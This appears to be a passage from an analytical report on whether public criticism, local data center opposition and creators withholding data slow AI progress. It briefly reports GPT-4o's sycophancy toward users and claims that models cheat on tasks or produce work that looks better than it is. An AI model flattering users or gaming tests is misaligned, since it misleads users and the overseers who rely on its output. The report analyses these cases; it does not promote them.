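After the withdrawal, OpenAI added flattery tests to its checks before each release. It also said it would block a release over bad behavior even if users seemed to like the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to change its core training methods. For GPT-5, which came out that August, it scored answers for flattery and used the score as a reward signal. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5's flattery score was almost two-thirds lower than GPT-4o's.

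Public complaints probably led OpenAI to withdraw the update sooner, but the company was also monitoring how people used it and might have withdrawn it a little later without the complaints. The episode did little to advance frontier capability. It gave users a more honest chatbot, which could help adoption, and took up time that OpenAI's researchers could have spent on other work.

When users make opposite complaints about a model's personality, the developer has to decide which users to disappoint. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

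### A test made from embarrassing mistakes

Google has built a test from the kind of error people mock online. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with a collection of popular posts from X and Reddit that showed new models failing at easy tasks. They used these posts to choose which basic skills to test, then wrote new questions for each skill.

A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple to explain and easy for people without special knowledge, and it had to be surprising that a leading model failed it. These are much the same qualities that make a mistake worth sharing. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

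The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four closely related ones. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But those five averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four related questions correctly on repeated attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

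The top models can therefore do these tasks, but not reliably. This matters for AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person checking each one. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it has less than a 50% chance of finishing 23 steps without a mistake. Agents do some of the work at AI companies, so making them more reliable could speed up research more than fixing ChatGPT's flattery did.

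Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% came from misjudging position, direction or a path in a picture and 23% from miscounting objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. These findings are more useful to developers than ridicule because they show that longer reasoning will not fix most of these errors.

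Google has also offered the public $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that models still get wrong, and Rojas expects the winning entries to shape later versions of the exam. Google keeps 432 of the exam's 544 questions private so that developers cannot raise their scores by training on the answers.

The exam came out on November 24, 2026, too recently to have improved any model. The high scores also don't prove that developers had fixed the original mistakes. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions in May and June using five models, including a small, cheap one, and a single wrong answer could qualify a question. Some of the best models might already have done well on the exam then.

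SimpleBench, an older test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, gives a better idea of how long such weaknesses last. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, which for a long time was higher than any model's score. The gap has since closed, and the test's creators have crossed out the statement that people still beat every model. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from developers working on this kind of question and how much from better models in general.

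### Why some faults are easier to fix

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task's answers are to check, the more easily AI learns the task. He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gives a practical reason in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). A model can practice a task if it can start over after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get a score for each one.

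The neon sign question meets all of these conditions. A model can answer thousands of questions like it in an hour, and a computer can compare each answer with the right one. But if the complaint is that a model's essays are shallow, somebody with good judgment has to read every essay. This is slow and expensive, and readers may disagree.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. A reviewer's rejection is a detailed complaint about quality, but it may take an expert hours to write, so a company cannot collect millions of them as it can test scores on programming tasks.

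People also use "slop" for several problems, and better training can fix only some of them. The table sorts the main ones by what a developer could do about them.

| What someone may mean by "slop" | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Repeated phrases that make AI writing easy to spot | Count them automatically and train the model to avoid them |
| Poor work on questions with no clear right answer | Pay experts to judge it, which is slow |
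| Less effort than the model is capable of | Reward better work, if graders can recognize it |
| Work that looks better than it is | Use graders who are hard to fool, since ordinary ratings can make this worse |
| Mediocre videos that people enjoy watching | Very little |
| Large amounts of cheap material on websites | Very little, and cheaper models may add to it |

A company that promises to reduce slop may fix only the easiest problem. If it removes the repeated phrases but leaves the poor reasoning, readers lose a useful warning sign. *On Slop* similarly says that writers need to fix both the style and the thinking. It is optimistic that they can, because even prose, which is a matter of taste, improved quickly once there was a test for it.

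The engineer Jay Kruer is much less optimistic. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026), he argues that developers can teach a model almost any specific task with clear standards, but that small changes to the task often make the model fail or cheat. Preventing cheating requires an exact description of what counts as success, and few experts know how to write one. Computer chip companies do write such descriptions, and Kruer says they have about three engineers specifying and checking a processor for every one designing it.

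The results of Humanity's First Exam partly support Kruer. Models did worse when they had to answer small variations of a question consistently, but the best ones still passed most groups of questions. Kruer's stronger point seems to be that a complaint can be easy to make but very expensive to turn into a good test.

Developers will probably fix complaints about code sooner than complaints about writing. They can test code by running it, and customers have a financial reason to want code that is simple and easy to maintain. Soohoon Choi, quoted by Willison, argues that competition will push AI companies toward good code for this reason. Better coding also helps with AI research, so complaints from programmers are more likely than complaints about AI pictures to speed up progress in frontier capability.

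### Meta after Llama 4

Critics can also push a company to improve without saying how. After the US elections in November 2026, the technology journalist Nilay Patel said that AI products were not good enough to make people accept the downsides, such as noisy data centers. Patel thought the industry would keep facing hostility until it made better products. An AI company that agreed might respond to criticism by spending more on research.

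In April 2025, Meta released two models in its Llama 4 family, and many developers found them worse than they had expected from Meta's published results. Meta had also entered a specially tuned version in LMArena, a ranking in which people vote on answers from unnamed models. When users learned that this was not the version they could download, some accused Meta of misleading them.

Two months later, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Meta then set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited researchers from rivals, reportedly offering some more than $100 million.

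Meta also increased its spending on data centers and chips, but most of that increase cannot have been a response to criticism of Llama 4. In January 2025, before Llama 4 came out, Meta already planned to raise its capital spending from about $39 billion in 2024 to between $60 billion and $65 billion. Less than four weeks after the release, it raised the range to between $64 billion and $72 billion. Going by the midpoint of each range, Meta had planned about four-fifths of the increase before the release.

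The criticism may not explain the rest either. Meta attributed the change to extra data centers for AI and more expensive hardware, and companies usually take much longer than four weeks to plan data centers. Capital spending was also rising quickly across the industry, including at companies whose models people liked.

There is some evidence that Llama 4 affected the hiring, apart from the order of events, which alone would not show cause. Meta brought in an outsider to take charge and reorganized its AI teams, which a company satisfied with its models would have been less likely to do. News reports at the time, citing unnamed insiders, said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was frustrated by Llama 4's quality and reception.

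Even so, the effect of the public reception is hard to separate from the effect of the model's quality. Meta could compare Llama 4 with rival models itself, and Zuckerberg might have replaced the leadership after seeing those results even without public criticism. The accusations about LMArena could have added to the pressure by embarrassing the company, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much.

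The hiring also added less to AI research than it did to Meta. Wei, for example, helped create OpenAI's o1 model and now works at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, Meta gains work that OpenAI loses. Very high pay might attract new people to the field, but they take years to train. If the criticism did cause Meta's recruiting, it may have helped Meta catch up more than it sped up progress on the best systems.

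### Whether critics should test AI

The business school professor Ethan Mollick wants people who dislike AI to help developers find its faults. On the comedian Adam Conover's podcast *Factually!*, he said that people who dismiss AI as a scam are leaving the conversation about how to reduce its harms. Bender quotes him as wanting more critics to test "the hardest possible case of trying to make AI work" and not give up before it works.

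Bender answered, "No, thank you." She says it is not her job to supply tests that companies can use to advertise their products, or to find faults for them without pay. She also rejects the idea that refusing to test AI means refusing to discuss it. *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) also rejects a compromise in which people recognize AI's harms but look for responsible ways to use it.

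Mollick's request has some benefits even for people who distrust AI. When a model fails a hard test, hospitals and schools can learn not to rely on that model. Critics who know what current models can do are also less likely to make false claims. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has mostly failed to engage with the technology and has left the debate to the right.

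But Bender is right that good tests help the companies, so someone who wants AI to improve more slowly has a reason not to write them. Helping by accident is much harder to avoid, because anyone who posts a funny mistake to show that AI is useless also shows developers what to fix. Google used such posts whether or not their writers wanted to help. Bender's criticisms of working conditions and data centers don't help developers in this way, because training a model to give better answers wouldn't address them.

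Her refusal probably affects developers little, because they can pay other people to look for faults, and many users report them for free. It would matter more if experts in a field refused together, especially in subjects where companies need expert judgment and cannot check answers automatically.

Other critics test AI companies' claims from outside the companies. In a May 2026 article in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the records of the run. They gave Google credit for publishing the exact cost and called for independent researchers to run tests like this properly. Even if the criticism doesn't improve Google's agents, a company that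 reads the article may wait for better evidence before replacing programmers.

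## How local opposition to data centers affects computing power

Residents who fight data centers could slow AI by limiting its supply of compute. In 2026, Americans blocked or delayed projects that developers had valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. The actual loss of compute has been far smaller, because developers would never have finished many of these projects and can move others.

### The steps to approval

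A data center developer needs land, electricity and permits. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) consider a project risky until it has at least two of the three. They work with SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks data centers through local filings and satellite images. Developers also have to pay deposits on transformers and other equipment, which can take years to arrive.

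Zoning rules divide a town or county into districts and list what people may build in each. Where the rules allow data centers *by right*, a developer can go ahead after routine checks, and the neighbors have little say. Elsewhere, the developer must ask local officials to rezone the land or grant an exception, and the officials usually hold a public hearing before voting.

Residents have the most power when a project needs rezoning. In August 2025, several hundred people came to a hearing in Monroe County, Georgia, about a project worth roughly $6 billion. Officials rejected the rezoning 5–0 at the hearing, according to *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026).

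The developer also needs a connection to the electricity grid, which takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power from gas, but they then need air pollution permits, which residents can also object to.

Local governments and courts can block or delay a data center even after it has been approved. The board of Peculiar, Missouri, voted 6–0 in April 2024 to rezone land for a $1.5 billion data center. Six months later, it voted unanimously to remove data centers from the uses allowed under its zoning code. In Warrenton, Virginia, the town council approved an Amazon data center, but a court order stalled it.

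American data center projects take about 24 months on average to go from approval to running chips, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If a county refuses a project in late 2026, the developer therefore loses computing power that would have arrived around the end of 2028.

### What residents object to

Most Americans do not want a data center near them. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten opposed one, including 48% who strongly opposed it (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) put the share at nearly two-thirds in late August. In the newest poll, from November, it was 57% (Rasmussen Reports, *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*). The pollsters asked different questions of different groups, so the lower figure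 doesn't mean that opposition is fading.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to data centers rose from 49% in a survey that ended in March to 61% in one that ended in July. Over the same months, the share of people who thought the government did too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

Public opinion on data centers could shift again, because many people have not thought much about them. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that many people are still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. In a June poll, few people said they knew a lot about them (CBS News, *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, 2026).

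Water is the most common complaint. According to Gutierrez, Heatmap Pro, a service that tracks energy and data center projects, analyzed press reports and found that water was an issue in more than 40% of the disputes in 2025. Electricity use and prices came next. People also object to noise, air pollution from gas generators and the loss of farmland.

In the seven disputes that Gutierrez studied closely, secrecy was the most consistent complaint. Google concealed its role in an Indianapolis project behind a shell company for nearly six months, until a resident's public records request led a reporter to identify it. Crowds then chanted "Go away, Google!" outside a city council meeting.

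In *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, Garimella (2026) thinks distrust matters more than the practical complaints. He finds no good evidence that data centers raised electricity prices significantly through 2024. But residents often refuse to believe anything a company promises, and offers of money make them more suspicious. Data centers also have few local defenders because even a very large one may employ only a few hundred people once it opens.

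The quality of AI output may affect how much people will put up with from a data center, even though these complaints are not about quality. Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for Congress in Michigan, complained that a data center uses a town's power and threatens its water so that someone else can "ask meaningless questions and queries to your ChatGPT." People might accept some noise if they think AI cures diseases, but they have no reason to if they think it makes slop. Contempt for AI's products could therefore help opponents win votes at local hearings, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

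### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion, which roughly matches its total for all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports another 45 in the second quarter, worth $68 billion. Those 45 equaled more than half the number of large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

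Opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to a narrower count by Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. Local governments formally rejected seven of them and used zoning bans to stop four, while developers withdrew the other five. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the combined value of the 16 projects at $64 billion.

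Heatmap Pro has the highest estimate of cancellations. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Projects | Announced value | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | 75 | about $130 billion | blocked or delayed |
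| Data Center Watch, via TechSpot | April–June | 45 | $68 billion | blocked or delayed |
| Relae, via McLaren | July–September | 16 | $64 billion | stopped |
| Heatmap News | July–September | not given | about $130 billion | cancelled |
| Heatmap News | January to early October | not given | at least $260 billion | cancelled |

Heatmap Pro's value for the third quarter is twice Relae's. Different rules probably explain part of the gap. For its July report, Relae included only projects that were at least 100 megawatts or that developers had described as serving AI. It also required evidence that opposition had directly caused the outcome. Heatmap Pro includes any data center that a developer cancelled after sustained local opposition, even if there were other reasons.

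The summary of Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, puts Relae's total since 2024 at $271 million. This must mean $271 billion, since the third quarter alone came to $64 billion. That quarterly figure is easy to confuse with Data Center Watch's estimate for the ten or eleven months up to March 2025, which is coincidentally also $64 billion.

The number of cancellations is more reliable than their value, and it has risen. Heatmap Pro counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The projects canceled in 2025 would together have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity.

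### Delayed, speculative and relocated projects

A count of "blocked or delayed" projects combines those that start two months late with those that never start. Even in Relae's July report, which people often cite as a count of cancellations, 14 of the 46 projects had only stalled.

The dollar values are also unreliable. Carbon Direct (2026) had values for only 35 of those 46 projects. The July report's headline figure of more than $170 billion is close to the top of a range that starts at $137 billion. Heatmap News compares its $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies will spend this year, but a large project's announced value can cover many years of spending, including later phases the developer might never build.

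Many cancelled projects were already unlikely to open on time. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Data City, a planned 5-gigawatt campus whose first 300 megawatts were due in 2026. Its developer's website had little on it except a "Contact Us" button, and satellite images showed no construction. When a county rejects a project with no customer, equipment or grid connection, the decision is a real victory for opponents but may not reduce the computing power available to AI companies.

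Developers can also build somewhere else. Large companies secure land in several places and often withdraw before a vote, so that other counties cannot point to a public defeat. In Indianapolis, Google withdrew minutes before the city council was due to decide, which allowed it to apply again after three months instead of a year. The AI Now Institute, which wants a temporary federal ban on new data centers, complains in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that developers respond to local resistance by choosing nearby places with weaker protections. One project that met resistance in Memphis moved across the state line.

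Suppose a company needs only one data center but applies in three counties. If two refuse, a tracker could list two cancelled projects even though the company got all the compute it wanted.

On the other hand, the trackers miss some losses. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so Heatmap News considers its own total an undercount. No tracker can count the projects that developers decided not to propose because they expected opposition.

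In Troup County, Georgia, a developer proposed to spend $9.7 billion on a campus that would use nearly 600 megawatts, or about $16 billion per gigawatt. If the price includes AI chips, it can be closer to $50 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, Heatmap Pro's $260 billion would represent roughly 5 to 16 gigawatts. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that developers have announced about 190 gigawatts since 2024. Opponents therefore helped to cancel perhaps 3% to 8% of what developers had announced, and a smaller share of what they would have built.

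### The spread of local moratoria

A growing number of local governments have temporarily stopped accepting or approving any data center proposals. For *Moratorium Nation*, Bommarito (2026) used AI agents to collect about 4,400 documents and found 222 moratoria in 30 states by April 2026. About 207 of them covered data centers, and the rest covered projects such as solar farms and batteries. Of those with a known date, six came in 2024, 59 in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026.

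The data page for *Moratorium Nation* (2026) lists 148 of the 222 moratoriums as active and 24 as pending or proposed. The other 50 had expired, or local governments had replaced or withdrawn them.

The pace of new data center moratoria then increased again. A chart in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026), based on Bommarito's data, shows 173 in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025.

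A moratorium gives officials time to study a new kind of building and write rules for it. The median length is one year, but some end early and others are extended. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day pause after less than five weeks because it had created a new zoning district. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day pause in July 2025 and has extended it several times.

Many moratoria cover places where nobody was about to build. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031 without having received a specific proposal, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues checked four Indiana counties with moratoria and found no data centers there, only projects at an early stage. A map of moratoria therefore makes the loss of compute look larger than it is. But each moratorium removes an alternative site for developers refused by another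 county, and this will matter more as moratoria multiply.

Virginia and Pennsylvania do not let local governments impose moratoria. Virginia's Loudoun County, the world's largest data center market, decided that it could not legally stop accepting applications. Instead, it now requires special permission for each new data center. A permanent change like this could slow construction more than dozens of one-year pauses in counties with no data centers, because developers want to build in Loudoun.

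### New York, Texas and Maine

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on very large data centers. The order pauses permits for up to a year for facilities that use 50 megawatts or more (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). SemiAnalysis estimates that it has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity (reported by Davis and Olson).

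This estimate of delayed capacity is one of the few that measure the effect of opposition in gigawatts instead of announced dollars. If New York starts issuing permits again after a year, developers could still build the whole gigawatt. They could lose part of it permanently if the new rules make some sites too expensive, or recover part of it early by building in another state.

In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused connections to the state's grid and ordered an audit of projects whose developers wanted to connect. Davis and Olson say the audit is adding months of delay. Texas matters more than New York because it has one of the country's largest concentrations of planned data centers.

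The state had a practical reason to check. By April, its grid operator was considering requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the most electricity Texas had ever used at once. Data centers accounted for over 87% of this, or about 357 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues think that 311 gigawatts of data center demand will never materialize, which leaves roughly 46 gigawatts of serious requests. If the audit delays even a tenth of those, it will affect several times as much capacity as New York's order. But it might help serious developers later by removing speculative projects from the queue. Texas would have had to sort through these requests even if everybody liked data centers, so the whole delay can't be attributed to public hostility.

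Maine nearly acted before New York. Its legislature passed a bill to pause data centers of 20 megawatts or more until 2027, but the governor vetoed it in April. Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 megawatts of data centers planned in the whole state, so the pause would have hardly affected AI companies. The bill attracted national attention mainly because other states might have copied it. According to the Rockefeller Institute, legislators elsewhere have introduced similar bills, including a three-year moratorium in Pennsylvania and one in Vermont that would last until 2030.

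### Project Jupiter

Opposition to a single large project can limit computing power more than opposition across a whole state with few data centers. For example, Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, as part of OpenAI's data center program, Stargate.

The campus was going to generate its own electricity with gas turbines at two plants. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs a more demanding permit, so the applicant asked for limits of 248.9 and 249.97 tons. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, the regulators postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plan to change its application.

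Oracle gave up on the turbines in April and proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells also run on gas, and the campus needed a new pipeline to deliver it. The state's land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Staff at the federal energy regulator then objected because the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route, and several environmental groups joined the case. In May, the regulator began a full review that made the pipeline's August deadline impossible to meet.

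Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to get its first power in 2029. They think organized opposition slowed every step. But the public comments were only one reason for a three-month postponement, and turbines were so scarce that the applicant had not settled on a model. Opponents probably caused some months of the roughly two-year delay, and better paperwork might have prevented some of the rest.

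The pipeline would carry enough gas to generate roughly 2.4 gigawatts if the fuel cells turn half of the gas's energy into electricity. When complete, Project Jupiter would therefore be more than twice as large as all the capacity that New York's order has delayed. Losing it for two years could put OpenAI behind its rivals even if the industry as a whole hardly slowed. Davis and Olson reported in October that Oracle had acted to protect itself from the cost of the delays.

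### Shortages of power and equipment

Data centers often open late even when no one protests. In March 2025, a developer promised the AI cloud company Nebius 50 megawatts of capacity in New Jersey within about four months. Suppliers delivered equipment late, the cooling took longer than expected to install, and the work took ten or eleven months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still call very fast.

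Other withdrawals have mixed causes. Fortune (2026) describes a developer that withdrew a 250-megawatt project in North Carolina after protests and petitions. The developer blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. If the protests led officials to change the rules, then the protesters caused the withdrawal, but anyone tracking these projects would have to investigate the county's politics to find out.

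Some estimates of delay are much larger than the counts of opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a warning by the data company Sightline Climate that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction. In July, the energy intelligence company Currence published a similar estimate of 30% to 50% and also found about 11 gigawatts with no visible construction. Both companies mention local opposition, but they give at least as much weight to power and equipment.

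In an article for SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen and colleagues strongly dispute such estimates. They say that just two of the largest cloud companies had more capacity under construction than the 5 gigawatts Sightline found in the entire United States. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other companies build and rent out. Checking individual sites, as SemiAnalysis does, seems better than adding up announcements. But the article came out in June, before New York's order and the Texas audit, and SemiAnalysis has a reason to criticize competing forecasts because it sells its own.

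Equipment shortages can also reduce the effect of opposition. One essential part of large transformers takes three to five years to arrive, and several big manufacturers have sold their main products three to four years in advance. If a county stops a project that has ordered transformers, the manufacturer can sell them to the next customer in line, and the chips can go to another site.

Local opposition reduces total computing power only when approved sites become scarcer than everything else a data center needs. For example, if the supply of electrical transformers limited the country to 100 new data centers in a year and developers had 150 approved sites, opponents could block 30 sites without reducing the number built. Blocking 70 would leave only 80 sites, so 20 fewer data centers would be built. Developers currently have far more early projects than they can finish, though not all of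 these have good sites.

### Lost gigawatts and new ones

SemiAnalysis expects that the United States could add more than 50 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, according to Davis and Olson. Nearly half of that capacity is already at an advanced stage of construction. The gigawatt that New York's order has delayed is about 2% of those additions. By the earlier calculation, losing it would delay AI progress by about five days if companies could not replace it elsewhere.

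The 50-gigawatt figure may be too high. If only the half at an advanced stage opens in 2027, New York's share rises to about 4%. S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) projected in January that data centers would need 82.3 gigawatts in 2026 and 167 gigawatts in 2030, an increase of about 21 gigawatts a year. New York's delay would be about 5% of that annual growth. This would still delay AI companies by less than two weeks.

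If all 2.4 gigawatts of Project Jupiter had been due in 2027, which is unlikely, Jupiter and New York together would account for about 7% of the 50 gigawatts. Nobody has published a comparable figure for Texas. The known delays therefore amount to a small share of one year's construction, and shortages and mistakes caused part of them.

Construction has continued to grow despite the delays and moratoria, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*. Davis and Olson's map shows 181 data centers under construction and 539 planned, and developers have signed $1 trillion in leases to support the expansion. But most data centers that open in 2027 received approval before the moratoria of 2026, so the new restrictions will have more effect on those that open in 2028 and 2029.

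### How much opposition would slow growth

A growth loss would require opponents to stop a substantial share of new capacity every year. Suppose that compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, so companies add 1.5 units for every unit they already have. If opponents permanently stop a share *f* of each year's additions, compute grows by this factor instead:

yearly growth factor = 1 + 1.5 × (1 − f)

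Lowering the growth rate by 10%, from 2.5-fold to 2.28-fold, requires an *f* of about 15%. With 50 gigawatts of additions a year, opponents would have to stop about 7 gigawatts every year, and companies would have to replace none of it. Halving the growth rate requires an *f* of about 61%, or 31 gigawatts a year. New York's order was a one-time delay of less than 1 gigawatt.

If every data center took six months longer to approve, compute would eventually fall about six months behind where it would otherwise have been, then grow at its old rate. That delay would be much longer than any that cancellations have caused so far. Growth would stay lower only if the waits kept getting longer or if governments limited how much companies could build each year. Companies could avoid part of a predictable wait by applying earlier.

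In *The new existential threat to AI*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe how such restrictions could come about. In their scenario, voters turn against data centers, Democrats compete to block them, and Republicans stop defending the industry because doing so loses them votes. Fewer new projects then go ahead, AI companies get less compute, and investors begin to doubt that AI will keep growing. Investors' doubts could make the loss of compute much worse, since the largest companies now depend partly on outside money to build.

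In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed strict new requirements on data center developers, a year after welcoming a $20 billion Amazon project. But requirements like these often slow a project or raise its cost without stopping it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay reduces the lifetime value of a typical 100-megawatt American data center by $543 million, or about 5%. A developer would pay a lot to avoid that loss, but would usually still profit from building late.

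Even a national ban on new permits would take time to affect AI. Companies could finish the data centers they had already started, and most of the capacity the ban blocked would not have opened for at least two years anyway. Companies could also replace old chips in existing buildings with new ones that do more computing with the same electricity.

### Building in other countries

Companies that cannot build in the United States have a strong reason to consider other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries, not including China. The United States and the United Arab Emirates ranked highest, mainly because projects there open quickly. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

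Countries that attract data centers may not have room for everything the United States would have built. About three-quarters of the world's most powerful AI compute was in the United States in 2025. If new construction is distributed the same way, other countries would have to build 30% more than they otherwise would to replace a tenth of American additions, and two and a half times as much to replace half. They could perhaps replace a tenth within a few years, but replacing half would require far more electricity, equipment and construction workers than they have ready.

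Europe has been especially slow. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building very large AI data centers. By December, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 advanced chips, while the Commission had not formally asked for proposals. The major AI data centers reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. The United Arab Emirates builds faster, but a war in the region could delay its projects, and American officials might not want the most capable AI systems to depend on data centers there.

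Other countries could therefore make up for scattered American bans, but probably not for a long national ban. Companies that move may also face opposition abroad. Data Center Watch now tracks campaigns against data centers in Europe, Australia and South Africa, where residents raise many of the same concerns about electricity and water.

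## Whether creators can slow AI by withholding their work

Writers, artists and musicians can try to deprive AI companies of data by blocking the programs that collect web pages for training and by suing companies that copy their work without permission.

### What models learn from human work

A language model gets most of its general knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Most of this text comes from web pages, books and computer code. Image generators learn from pictures with captions, and music generators learn from recordings.

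Withholding one person's work makes almost no difference to a model. A novelist who withdrew ten books would remove about a million words from a training set of several trillion. Creators can therefore affect a model only if very many of them act together, or if they own something the AI company cannot get elsewhere.

### How much of the web blocks AI crawlers

Crawlers are programs that collect web pages. A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but the people who run the crawlers can ignore the request. The owner can also set the site to block crawlers it recognizes.

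*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found a rapid rise in websites asking AI crawlers to stay away. Within a year, these requests came to cover about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and more than 28% of the text from its most important sources.

The newest web-wide count is from August and September 2025. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular websites, and 25.2% of the top thousand, fully blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in robots.txt. Of the top million, 9.1% blocked Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot.

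In a newer sample, from November 2026, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 17.9% of 569 startup websites mentioned an AI crawler in robots.txt, though a mention doesn't always block the crawler. Only three sites blocked a crawler that AI search tools use. Startups want chatbots to recommend them, so these figures are weak evidence about newspapers or artists.

Counts of robots.txt files also miss some blocking. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 16.9% of reputable news sites refused to send pages to two Anthropic crawlers, but fewer than half of those sites disallowed the crawlers in robots.txt. Only 9.8% of misinformation sites refused them. If companies respect these blocks, the text they can still collect will be somewhat less reliable on average.

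Blocking a crawler does not remove copies it has already made. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive many developers use, has pages going back to 2008. A newspaper that blocks crawlers today mostly withholds its future articles, and other sites may republish those.

### Training with and without the blocked sites

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a model loses when its developer respects websites' requests not to be crawled. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and made a second version without any site whose robots.txt blocked at least one of the main AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens.

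They trained one model on each version. Both had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and processed 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the blocked material averaged 42.8%, and the one trained with it averaged 42.5%.

The small lead is probably noise. It comes entirely from one test with two possible answers, on which the second model did barely better than guessing. On the other nine tests, the model that respected the blocks was about 0.3 points behind.

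Fan and colleagues then trained a third model without text from 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. This model averaged 42.6%. The loss was so small partly because facts and whole passages from blocked sites also appear elsewhere. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with the New York Times website. After the researchers removed the blocked sites, 0.267% still did.

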